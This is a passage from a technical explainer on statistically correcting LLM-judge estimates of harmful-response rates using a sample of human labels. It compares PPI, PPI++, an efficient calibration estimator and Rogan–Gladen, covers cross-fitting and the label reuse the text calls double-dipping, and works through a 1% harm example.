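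With the true μ and π in it, the score ψ is also the influence function of the harm rate, usually written φ. An influence function describes how much each observation moves the estimate. In large samples, the error of a good estimate is approximately the average of φ over the N responses, so its variance is Var(φ)/N. For the harm rate,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mu(X)\bigr) + E\!\left[\frac{\mu(X)\bigl(1-\mu(X)\bigr)}{\pi(X)}\right]$$

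The variance of μ(X) arises because some responses are more likely to be harmful than others, so a different set of N responses would have a different mix. The other term is the uncertainty about the human label that remains once X is known, divided by π because people label only some of the responses. If people labelled everything, π would be 1 and the sum would reduce to θ(1 − θ), the standard variance for a proportion.

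Var(φ) is called the efficiency bound. In large samples, and without further assumptions about the data, no estimator can have a worst-case error over distributions close to the true one that is smaller than this bound. Kennedy describes it as the counterpart of the classical Cramér–Rao bound, but for problems with no fixed model.

An estimate that uses the wrong μ̂ misses the bound. When π is known, the extra variance per response is

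$$E\!\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\bigl(\hat\mu(X)-\mu(X)\bigr)^2\right]$$

When the items for human labelling are chosen at random, the judge's errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Chen and colleagues use this to compare the common corrections, which differ mainly in the μ̂ they imply. PPI uses the judge's label itself as μ̂ and reaches the bound only if the judge is perfect. PPI++ multiplies the label by a weight λ. If the labels are harmful/harmless and λ is chosen optimally, PPI++ reaches the bound for methods that use only the judge's label.

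The loss of precision can be larger than the gain from using the judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited LLM judges for occupational measurement of AI. The corrected intervals for the average rating were 2% to 12% wider than intervals from the human labels alone, and the judges predicted human ratings no better than a simple model based on word frequencies.

### Why the human labels can't do two jobs at once

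The bias formula treats μ̂ as a fixed function, which is reasonable for an off-the-shelf judge whose prompt the evaluator wrote before seeing any human labels. It isn't reasonable if the evaluator fine-tuned the judge, chose its prompt or set its cutoff using the same human-labelled sample that later corrects it. Kennedy calls this reuse "double-dipping."

In the extreme case, a judge fine-tuned on the human-labelled responses memorises their labels. Its predictions on those responses equal the human labels, so the correction is exactly zero and the estimate is the same as the plug-in estimate, with whatever bias the judge has on the other responses.

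Partial memorisation of the human labels leaves part of the judge's bias uncorrected. Suppose training moves each prediction on the human-labelled sample a quarter of the way towards the human label and leaves all other predictions unchanged. The measured error is then a quarter too small. For the judge in the 1% case, the correction removes 1.41 of the 1.88 percentage points of bias, so the estimate averages 1.47%.

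Even slight overfitting can bias the estimate in a large sample. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed a predictor that is perfect except that it absorbs a small share of the noise in each outcome it trained on. Although that share shrinks nearly as fast as 1/√N, where N is the sample size, the resulting bias grows relative to the sampling error as N increases. In their simulation, fitting the predictor on one half of the data and applying it to the other half removed the bias.

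### Cross-fitting

Splitting the human-labelled sample in two solves the problem at a high price in labels, since half of them train the predictor and only the other half correct it. Cross-fitting rotates the parts so that every label does both jobs, but never for the same fitted predictor. For a human-labelled sample that the evaluator chose at random, it works as follows:

1. Divide the m human-labelled responses at random into K parts, called folds. *MEC* (2026) gives 5 or 10 as the typical number.
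2. Set fold k aside and fit a predictor, μ̂₋ₖ, on the human labels in the other folds. Every decision that uses human labels belongs in this step, including the choice of prompt and cutoff.
3. Apply μ̂₋ₖ to the N − m responses without a human label and average its predictions.
4. Apply μ̂₋ₖ to fold k, subtract each prediction from the human label, and average the differences.
5. Add the two averages to get an estimate, θ̂ₖ.
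6. Repeat for each fold, and average the K estimates.

As a formula, with mₖ responses in fold k,

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i:\,R_i=0}\hat\mu_{-k}(X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{j\in \text{fold }k}\bigl(Y_j-\hat\mu_{-k}(X_j)\bigr)$$

The correction compares each label with a prediction from a model that was not trained on that label. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this condition "no label leakage." Within each fold, μ̂₋ₖ acts as a fixed function, so the bias formula applies again and each θ̂ₖ is unbiased.

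This is essentially the cross-prediction method that *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes for evaluators who have no ready-made predictor. With 200 human labels and 10 folds, each predictor trains on 180 labels, and all 200 contribute to the correction. A single even split would leave 100 labels for training and 100 for the correction.

Cross-fitting also places no limit on how complicated the predictor can be. Older proofs assumed that the predictor came from a fairly simple class of functions, which can rule out methods such as random forests. When the predictor is trained on separate data, Kennedy needs only the mean and variance of the leftover error. That error is about the size of the predictor's own error divided by √n, so it becomes negligible as the predictor improves.

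### Trying many prompts and keeping the best

Evaluators may double-dip without training anything, by testing several prompts on the human-labelled sample and keeping the one that agrees best with the labels. They have good reason to compare prompts, because the examples in a prompt can bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in a judge's prompt. A skew towards "yes" raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one benchmark and 19.5 above it on another. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus.

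The problem comes from choosing a prompt with one set of labels and then reusing those labels. Suppose an evaluator in the 1% case tries 20 prompts, all with the same sensitivity and specificity as the judge in that case, on 200 randomly chosen responses that people have labelled. A typical prompt makes about four errors on those responses, nearly all false alarms. If the prompts err independently, the one with the fewest errors makes only about one, by chance.

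That prompt did well on the human-labelled sample by luck, and it is no better than the other 19 on the remaining responses. It overcounts harm by 1.88 points on those responses, but on the labelled sample the overcount appears to be only about 0.4 points. The evaluator subtracts 0.4 points from the judge's expected rate of 2.88% and reports about 2.5%, when the true rate is 1%. On a fresh human-labelled sample of 200, the measured overcount would average 1.88 points and the corrected rate would average 1%.

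Independent errors are close to the worst case. Real prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same responses, which reduces the effect. If all 20 prompts failed on exactly the same responses, none could score better than the others by chance.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a general formula for a closely related problem, in which a system proposes K changes to itself and keeps the one that scores best. If the scores are roughly normal and come from a fresh test set, the winner's score overstates its true quality by an average of

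$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_K is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100, so trying 100 prompts instead of 10 increases the overstatement by only about 60%. The overstatement is largest when the candidates are nearly equal, because then h² is near zero and the ranking is mostly noise.

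More human labels don't necessarily fix this. If the prompts are equally good, the standard error and the shortfall in the correction both shrink in proportion to 1/√m. In the 20-prompt example, the shortfall stays larger than the standard error at any sample size, so the confidence interval misses the true rate much more often than it should. If one prompt is better than the rest, it will nearly always be chosen once the sample is large enough, and the problem fades.

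An evaluator can avoid the problem by using separate labels to choose the prompt, or by repeating the choice inside each round of cross-fitting. The chosen prompt may then differ between rounds, which is harmless because each θ̂ₖ is an unbiased estimate of the same harm rate. The evaluator should also exclude from the correction any human-labelled responses used as worked examples in the judge's prompt, because the judge has been given their labels.

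### When reuse is harmless

Some predictors are too simple to memorise anything. The main example for harm rates is a calibration table with two cells. The evaluator divides the human-labelled sample into responses the judge flagged and responses it passed, then calculates the share of each group that people labelled harmful. These shares, μ̂(1) and μ̂(0), are the predictions for every flagged and every passed response, respectively.

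Within each cell, the differences between the human labels and their own average sum to zero, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p\,\hat\mu(1) + (1-\hat p)\,\hat\mu(0)$$

where p̂ is the share of all N responses that the judge flagged. The correction also vanished for the judge that memorised its training examples, but the consequences are very different. Performance on memorised examples is no guide to performance on other responses. Here, μ̂(1) is the harmful share in a random sample of flagged responses, so it is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share among all flagged responses, and the same goes for μ̂(0). Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate reaches the efficiency bound in large samples without any sample splitting.

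Small samples can still cause trouble because a cell may be empty. The judge in the 1% case flags 2.88% of responses, so a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including no flagged responses. The evaluator would then have no estimate of μ(1).

Tuning the single weight λ in PPI++ on the same labels is similarly safe in large samples. Fitting a curve that turns a judge's score into a probability of harm is also safe in large samples, provided the curve can only rise with the score. Kennedy lists bounded functions of this kind among the classes simple enough not to need sample splitting. However, a predictor that uses the full text of the response needs cross-fitting.

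### Where the idea came from

Neyman was working on hypothesis testing rather than estimation. Suppose a statistician wants to test a claim about one parameter, but the distribution of the data also depends on other unknown parameters, called nuisance parameters. The statistician can estimate these and insert the estimates into the test, but errors in them can change how often the test rejects a true claim. *Neyman's C(α) Test for Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2013) recounts Neyman's 1959 result that, in large samples, a test statistic behaves the same with any reasonably accurate estimates of the nuisance parameters if, and only if, it is orthogonal to their scores.

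Neyman also showed how to construct such a statistic. Let s_θ be the slope of the log-likelihood in the parameter of interest, and s_β its slope in the nuisance parameters. The orthogonal score is

$$s_\theta - B\,s_\beta$$

with the matrix B chosen to remove the part of s_θ that s_β can predict. The operation is the same as taking the residual from a regression. *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* (2015) describes it as a projection of the score away from the directions in which the nuisance parameters can move it.

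The formula for missing labels came from biostatistics. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, studied regressions in which some variables are missing for some subjects "either by design or happenstance." When only a sample is human-labelled, the other labels are missing by design, because the evaluator chooses which responses people label. Bang and Robins (2005) attribute the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator to this paper and a 1998 one by Rotnitzky, Robins and Scharfstein, and they credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) with showing that it is doubly robust. Their own contributions included an extension to data collected over time and a version that ordinary regression software could compute.

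Kennedy traces sample splitting in this kind of problem to work by Hasminskii and Ibragimov in 1978, and says it first appealed largely because it made proofs easier. In a 2018 paper in *The Econometrics Journal*, Chernozhukov and colleagues combined it with orthogonal scores in a general recipe for machine-learning predictors. By then, protecting the estimate from overfitting by flexible predictors mattered more than simplifying proofs.

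Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) apply this method to LLM judges in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They train a model, μ̂, to predict human ratings from the text, the rater's characteristics and the judge's rating, and correct it by cross-fitting. Because the judge's rating is only one input, the model can learn to give it less weight where it is unreliable.

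## How is the corrected rate computed?

When people have labelled a random sample of the responses, the natural starting point is the share of that sample they called harmful. The judge can improve on this because its labels cover every response. If it flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains slightly too few harmful responses, and the estimate should move up. The common corrections for yes/no labels all make an adjustment of this form:

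$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_m + \lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_m)$$

Ȳₘ is the harmful share of the human-labelled sample, p̂ is the share of all N responses that the judge flagged, and p̂ₘ is the share it flagged in the sample. The weight λ sets how far the difference between p̂ and p̂ₘ moves the estimate from Ȳₘ. Any λ chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because p̂ₘ equals p̂ on average over random samples, so the choice affects only the precision.

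In the 1% case, the judge flagged 288 of 10,000 responses. Suppose people label a random 500 of them, with these results:

| Human label | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless | 9 | 485 | 494 |
| Total | 14 | 486 | 500 |

When λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge and is 6/500, or 1.20%. Its standard error is √(0.012 × 0.988/500), or 0.49 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore extends 0.95 points either side, and the judge is worth using only if it narrows that interval.

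### PPI: full weight on the judge

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, in effect set λ to 1. Their formula starts from the judge's flag rate and subtracts the judge's average error in the human-labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - (\hat p_m - \bar Y_m)$$

In the example, the judge flagged 14 of the 500 sampled responses and people called 6 harmful, so the judge overcounted by 8/500, or 1.60 percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's rate of 2.88% gives a corrected rate of 1.28%.

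The variance has one term for each average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y-Y)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{N}$$

With yes/no labels, Var(Ŷ − Y) is the judge's error rate minus the square of its average signed error. The judge made 10 errors in 500, so this is 0.020 − 0.016², or 0.01974. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0000395. The other term is 0.0288 × 0.9712/10,000, or 0.0000028. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.65 points, so the interval is 1.28% ± 1.27 points, a third wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

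This variance formula treats the two averages as independent, which would be right if the 500 responses were separate from the 10,000. Here they are part of the 10,000, and the exact variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y-Y)$$

which gives ±1.22 points. (Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, has nearly the same formula for this case, but with Var(Ŷ)/N where Var(Y)/N belongs.) An evaluator who only wants the rate for these particular 10,000 responses can drop the Var(Y)/N term and report ±1.20. The equivalent figure for the human labels alone is ±0.93, so PPI loses on any of these calculations.

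### Why full weight can add noise

False alarms in the human-labelled sample add noise to the PPI estimate. Each one lowers the estimate by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of 500 responses would contain about 10 false alarms on average, but the number would typically vary by about 3 from one sample to another. That variation alone moves the estimate by about 0.6 points, which is more than the standard error of the human labels. With λ = 0, false alarms have no effect on the estimate.

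PPI improves on the human labels alone only if Var(Ŷ − Y) is smaller than Var(Y). Expanding the first of these variances turns the condition into

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)} > \frac12$$

The left side is the slope of a regression of the human label on the judge's label. For yes/no labels, it equals the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of passed responses that are harmful. When harm is rare, the second share is tiny, so PPI helps roughly when more than half of the judge's flags are correct. In the example, 5 of 14 flags are correct and the slope is 0.355.

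The same judge would pass this test on a more harmful model, because with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, correct flags outnumber false alarms once the true harm rate exceeds about 2.2%. In Wan and colleagues' data, where 4.6% of responses were harmful, seven of the eight judges had more correct flags than false alarms. The exception was OpenAI Moderation, with 13 correct flags and 45 false alarms.

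Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge that the original method can be worse than using only the human labels. In one of their simulations, they drew outcomes with a variance of 1 and made predictions by adding noise with the same variance. The slope is then ½, which is the threshold where PPI is exactly as precise as the human labels alone when predictions are plentiful. A tuned weight did much better than either, and in theory its interval is about 29% narrower.

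### PPI++: a tuned weight

PPI++ keeps the general formula and chooses λ to minimise the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda\hat Y)}{m} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{N}$$

When the human-labelled sample is part of the full set, the best weight is the regression slope itself, λ* = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ). The calculation for the example is:

- The covariance is 5/500 − (6/500)(14/500), or 0.009664.
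- The variance of the judge's labels in the sample is 0.028 × 0.972, or 0.027216.
- The weight is 0.009664/0.027216, or 0.355.
- The judge flagged 2.88% of the full set and 2.80% of the sample, so the adjustment is 0.355 × 0.08, or 0.03 points.
- The estimate is 1.20% + 0.03 points, or 1.23%.

Inserting λ = 0.355 into the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.41 points and an interval of ±0.81 points. Using the judge now gives a modest improvement, with an interval 15% narrower than the one from the human labels alone and 36% narrower than PPI's.

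Angelopoulos and colleagues write the best weight with an extra factor of 1 + r in the denominator, where r is the number of human-labelled responses divided by the number of others. Their version gives the same corrected rate. They compare the sample with the responses outside it, while the formula here compares the sample with the full set. Because the full set includes the sample, the difference between the two flag rates is smaller by the same factor of 1 + r.

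The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same small sample, but errors in it do little harm. With the sample inside the full set, a weight that misses λ* adds

$$(\lambda-\lambda^{*})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)\left(\frac1m-\frac1N\right)$$

to the variance. Because the error enters as a square, small misses cost almost nothing. The 0.355 rests mainly on 5 correct flags out of 14, a share with a standard error of 0.13. Missing the best weight by that much would widen the interval by less than 3%.

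The method also works when the human-labelled sample contains no flagged responses. The sample covariance is then zero, so λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

### The efficient estimator: a share in place of each label

A flagged response in the example has only about a 36% chance of being harmful, yet PPI starts by counting it as one whole harmful response. The efficient estimator, which is the two-cell calibration table described earlier, instead replaces each judge label with the share of responses with that label that people called harmful. These shares are μ̂(1) = 5/14 for flagged responses and μ̂(0) = 1/486 for passed ones, and the estimate is p̂ μ̂(1) + (1 − p̂) μ̂(0). For the full set, that gives:

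- 288 flagged responses × 5/14 = 102.9 harmful responses
- 9,712 passed responses × 1/486 = 20.0 harmful responses
- (102.9 + 20.0)/10,000 = 1.23%

About a sixth of the estimated harm comes from one response in the sample that the judge missed and the human labellers caught, because it represents 20 responses in the full set.

The variance is the efficiency bound for methods that use only the judge's label:

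$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{eff}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu(\hat Y))}{N}+\frac{E[\mu(\hat Y)(1-\mu(\hat Y))]}{m}$$

The quantity μ(1 − μ) is 0.230 for a flagged response and 0.002 for a passed one, and its average over the sample is 0.00842. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0000168, and the other term adds 0.0000004. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is again 0.41 points, so the interval is 1.23% ± 0.81 points.

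The match with PPI++ is no coincidence. Ŷ takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so

$$\mu(\hat Y)=\mu(0)+[\mu(1)-\mu(0)]\,\hat Y$$

The slope of that line, 5/14 − 1/486, is 0.355, the same as the PPI++ weight. The intercept μ(0) drops out because the formula uses only the difference between two averages of Ŷ. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in large samples. When the evaluator calculates λ from the sample as above, the two estimates are identical in any sample with both flagged and passed responses.

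The variance can also be written with ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge labels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{eff}})=\theta(1-\theta)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{m}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

The part of the human labels' variation that the judge can predict is averaged over N responses, and the rest is averaged over only m responses. In the example, ρ² is 0.29, which again gives ±0.81.

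All these symmetric intervals are rough, since the sample contains only six harmful responses. Chen and colleagues calculate theirs on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1 and extends the interval further above the estimate than below it. Their method gives a 95% interval of 0.63% to 2.37% for the tuned estimate and 0.47% to 3.43% for PPI.

### Rogan–Gladen: inverting the judge's error rates

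The expected flag rate is (1 − specificity) + J × θ. The Rogan–Gladen estimator solves this for θ, using the error rates found in the human-labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat p-(1-\widehat{\text{specificity}})}{\hat J}$$

The estimator takes the judge's flag rate, subtracts the rate the judge would produce if there were no harm, and divides the remainder by Ĵ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) to correct for the judge's imperfect discrimination. In the example, sensitivity is 5/6 (83.3%) and specificity is 485/494 (98.2%), so Ĵ is 0.815. The corrected rate is therefore (2.88% − 1.82%)/0.815 = 1.30%.

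Lee and colleagues give its large-sample variance. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the sample,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{RG}})=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

The three terms reflect uncertainty about the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The specificity term makes up 84% of the total here, even though it is estimated from 494 responses, because nearly all the responses are harmless. The interval is 1.30% ± 1.56 points.

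That interval includes negative rates, and the estimate can be negative too. With 15 false alarms instead of nine, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 3.04%, above the judge's overall flag rate of 2.88%, so the estimate would be negative. The efficient estimate always lies between 0 and 1 because it is an average of shares. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to the counts behind each error rate and is cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to 3.2%.

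Although it looks different, Rogan–Gladen is the general formula with λ = 1/Ĵ. Within the sample, the flag rate is exactly (1 − specificity) + Ĵ × Ȳₘ when all three quantities come from the sample. Subtracting this from the corresponding equation for the full set gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\bar Y_m+\frac{1}{\hat J}(\hat p-\hat p_m)$$

The adjustment is therefore 0.08/0.815, or 0.10 points. The methods compare as follows:

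| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.20% | ±0.95 points |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 0.355 | 1.23% | ±0.81 points |
| PPI | 1 | 1.28% | ±1.27 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.227 | 1.30% | ±1.56 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the efficient estimator and tuned PPI++ have the smallest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. This ordering follows from the weights. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*, and PPI uses a weight of 1 while Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J. When J is positive, λ* is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, so Rogan–Gladen is always at least as far from the minimum as PPI. The weights are all equal only when the judge is perfect.

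Their ordering doesn't include the estimate from human labels alone, whose rank depends on the judge. That estimate is better than PPI when λ* is below ½, and better than Rogan–Gladen when ρ² is below ½, as it is here.

A weak judge makes the gap much larger. As J approaches zero, the PPI++ weight does too, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, while the 1/J factor in the Rogan–Gladen correction grows without limit. *Bias and Uncertainty* cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner in which the Rogan–Gladen correction could produce a larger mean squared error than no correction. The main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that, under a strong assumption about the judge, the judge's error rates carry over to a set with a different harm rate.

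### Judges that give a score

When the judge gives a score instead of a yes/no label, PPI++ and the efficient estimator can part company. PPI++ still fits a straight line, but the chance of harm may not rise in equal steps. Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 to 3, with these results:

| Judge's score | Share of responses | Share that people call harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
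| 3 | 2% | 50% |

Responses scored 2 are harmful barely more often than those scored 1, while those scored 3 are harmful much more often. If N is much larger than m, PPI++ with the raw score gives an interval 12% narrower than the human labels alone, and the efficient estimator, which uses a separate harmful share for each score, gives one 24% narrower. PPI would count a score of 3 as three harmful responses. Subtracting the average error would still remove the bias, but the interval would be more than three times as wide as with the human labels alone.

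Turning the score into a yes/no label works well here only with the right cutoff. Flagging only scores of 3 keeps nearly all of the gain, while flagging scores of 2 and 3 reduces it to 5%. The efficient estimator needs no cutoff, but it does need enough human labels at every score, and a random sample of 500 would include only about ten responses scored 3. With a finer scale, the evaluator would have to merge neighbouring scores or fit a smooth curve.

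Chen and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a judge that sorted items into three groups and a human rating on a continuous scale. When the groups' average ratings were evenly spaced, all the corrections had equally wide intervals. As they raised the third group's average, the corrected intervals kept roughly the right coverage, but their widths differed. PPI gave the widest intervals, followed by PPI++. Estimating each group's average separately or fitting a flexible curve gave the narrowest.

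### How the methods perform in tests

For yes/no labels, Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 responses with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%, and people labelled 20, 100 or 200 of the responses (1%, 5% or 10%). They ran each combination 1,000 times. The plug-in estimate was often badly biased, and its intervals excluded the true rate far too often. The corrected intervals had close to their nominal 90% coverage, though Rogan–Gladen's were often wider than necessary.

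When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. When both were 60%, these intervals were about a tenth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. The gain over PPI depends heavily on the true rate. With sensitivity and specificity of 80% and a tenth of the responses labelled, the paper's variance formulas imply intervals 38% narrower than PPI's at a rate of 10%, but only 14% at a rate of 50%.

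The simulations also don't cover the conditions most typical of harm rates, which are a rate near 1% and a judge with high specificity. In large samples the methods still rank in the same order under these conditions, but the gaps between them need to be recalculated. In the worked example, Rogan–Gladen's interval is about twice as wide as the tuned one, rather than ten times as wide.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is unstable in small samples because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and both estimates can be far off when there are few human labels. A sample of 20 labels may contain only about three positive responses. The typical error was then 0.3 for the estimated sensitivity and 0.1 for the estimated specificity.

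For a test on real data, Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 human choices, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept the human labels for 10% of the comparisons and hid the rest. The goal was to estimate Claude's win rate, which was close to 50% in every pairing.

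| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they spanned most of the range from 0 to 1, so this is not a reason to prefer the method. They were this wide because the judges were poor. The estimated values of J were between 0.14 and 0.46, so the weight of 1/J at least doubled every chance difference between the sample and the full set. The plug-in estimate did well when the judge's errors happened to cancel, but in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, its intervals never contained the true win rate.

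The test shows which correction to prefer, but it doesn't show that the judges were worth using, because the paper reports no interval based on the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, the textbook 90% interval would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. Judges this weak could not have improved the estimate much.

According to a summary accompanying the ICML 2026 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, the calibration approach is often, "though not always", more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates directly. But when the human-labelled sample is random and the labels are yes/no, tuned PPI++ is never less precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

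### What PPI inherited from survey sampling

Survey statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed. They often had cheap but imperfect information about everyone in a population, such as an official register, and expensive interviews with a sample. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) traces the use of regression to combine the two to Cochran's 1942 work. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the general difference estimator in 1976.

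Mozer, a statistician at Bentley University, shows that PPI for an average is algebraically identical to that difference estimator, and that PPI++ matches the generalised regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. Mozer says the PPI literature doesn't fully acknowledge these equivalences, although Angelopoulos and colleagues do identify their PPI estimator of an average as the difference estimator in the original paper's discussion of related work.

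The efficient estimator for yes/no labels is just as old. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, used it at Norway's statistics office to combine an error-prone register of who was in the labour force with accurate interviews. Survey samplers call it post-stratification because it divides the sample into groups after the interviews and reweights the groups to their known sizes. Swensen credits Tenenbein with showing in 1970 that it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, and gives its variance in terms of the squared correlation.

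The survey tradition differs from PPI mainly in treating the population and its labels as fixed, so that only the choice of whom to interview is random. This suits an evaluator who wants the harm rate of one particular set of responses, and it gives the narrower intervals mentioned above: ±1.20 points for PPI and, by the same calculation, ±0.78 for the tuned estimate. PPI usually treats the responses as draws from a wider population, which suits an evaluator who wants to generalise to similar prompts.

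PPI mainly extends the correction from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. It also provides confidence intervals that don't rely on large-sample approximations, and it makes no assumptions about how the predictor works. PPI++ adds automatic tuning and faster computation for regression and similar problems. A harm rate is a simple average, so most of this is unnecessary, and the practical benefit is convenient software.

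In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast their approach with survey methods, which they describe as limited to simple quantities and not using machine learning. The claim about machine learning was already doubtful, since Mozer cites a 2017 review by Breidt and Opsomer of survey estimation with modern prediction techniques. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) uses Neyman orthogonality to explain why these estimators tolerate predictions that improve only slowly with more data. It also identifies the same problem with reused labels that cross-fitting addresses.

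### Corrected labels for further analysis

Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each response. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who have a model label many documents and then use the labels in a regression. They give every document a corrected label, which is its term in the orthogonal estimate. This label is the cross-fitted prediction μ̂, plus (human label − μ̂)/π if a person labelled the document. If μ̂ is the judge's label and every response has the same labelling probability, the average of the corrected labels is the PPI estimate. In the worked example, π is 0.05, so each difference counts 20 times. The nine false alarms in the human-labelled sample get corrected labels of −19, the one miss gets 20, and every other response keeps the judge's label. The corrected labels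 add up to 288 − 9 × 20 + 20 = 128, which is 1.28% of the 10,000 responses.

A corrected label of −19 can't be interpreted for a single response, but the errors average out across many. An evaluator can therefore use the corrected labels to study how harm varies with the prompt's language or the policy area, without a separate formula for each question. The labelling probability can also differ between responses, as long as the evaluator knows it and it is never zero. For a simple average, the main additions to PPI are these varying probabilities and the use of information beyond the judge's label.

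Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing data sets with 100 human labels and an open language model, Flan-UL2, as the judge. For toxicity, the model labelled only 57% of 500 texts correctly, and its plug-in estimate was off by 35 percentage points. The correction removed the bias and its confidence intervals had 94.8% coverage, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For misinformation, where the model labelled 78% of texts correctly, the typical error was 4.3 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone.

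## How much human labelling does a judge save?

In the worked example, people labelled 500 responses, and adding the judge's labels narrowed the confidence interval by 15%. Without the judge, the same precision would have required about 690 human labels. The judge therefore saved about 190 human labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace the labellers.

### The most a judge can save

With unlimited judge labels, the variance of the tuned estimate falls to

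$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(1-\rho^2)}{m}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Human labels alone give θ(1 − θ)/m. So m human labels with the judge are worth m/(1 − ρ²) without it, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is the judge's savings factor. Put the other way, the evaluator can reach the same precision with a share ρ² fewer human labels. If ρ² is 0.5, the factor is 2 and the evaluator needs half as many. Interval widths improve more slowly, because they depend on the square root: for a fixed number of human labels, a factor of 2 narrows the interval by 29%, and halving it takes a factor of 4.

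*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased estimator can do better than this with yes/no labels and a random human-labelled sample, however many judge labels it uses. The proof covers methods that use only the two sets of labels, so a predictor that also uses the responses themselves might do better.

For a yes/no judge, ρ² depends on the harm rate, Youden's J and the judge's expected flag rate p:

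$$\rho^2=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{p(1-p)}=J\times\lambda^{*}$$

Here λ* is the PPI++ weight, which is never above the judge's precision and is close to it when harm is rare. In the 1% case, J is 0.88, but only 31% of the judge's flags are correct. This low precision reduces ρ² to 0.27 and the savings factor to about 1.4.

The table shows how the factor changes if the judge stops missing harm or raises fewer false alarms.

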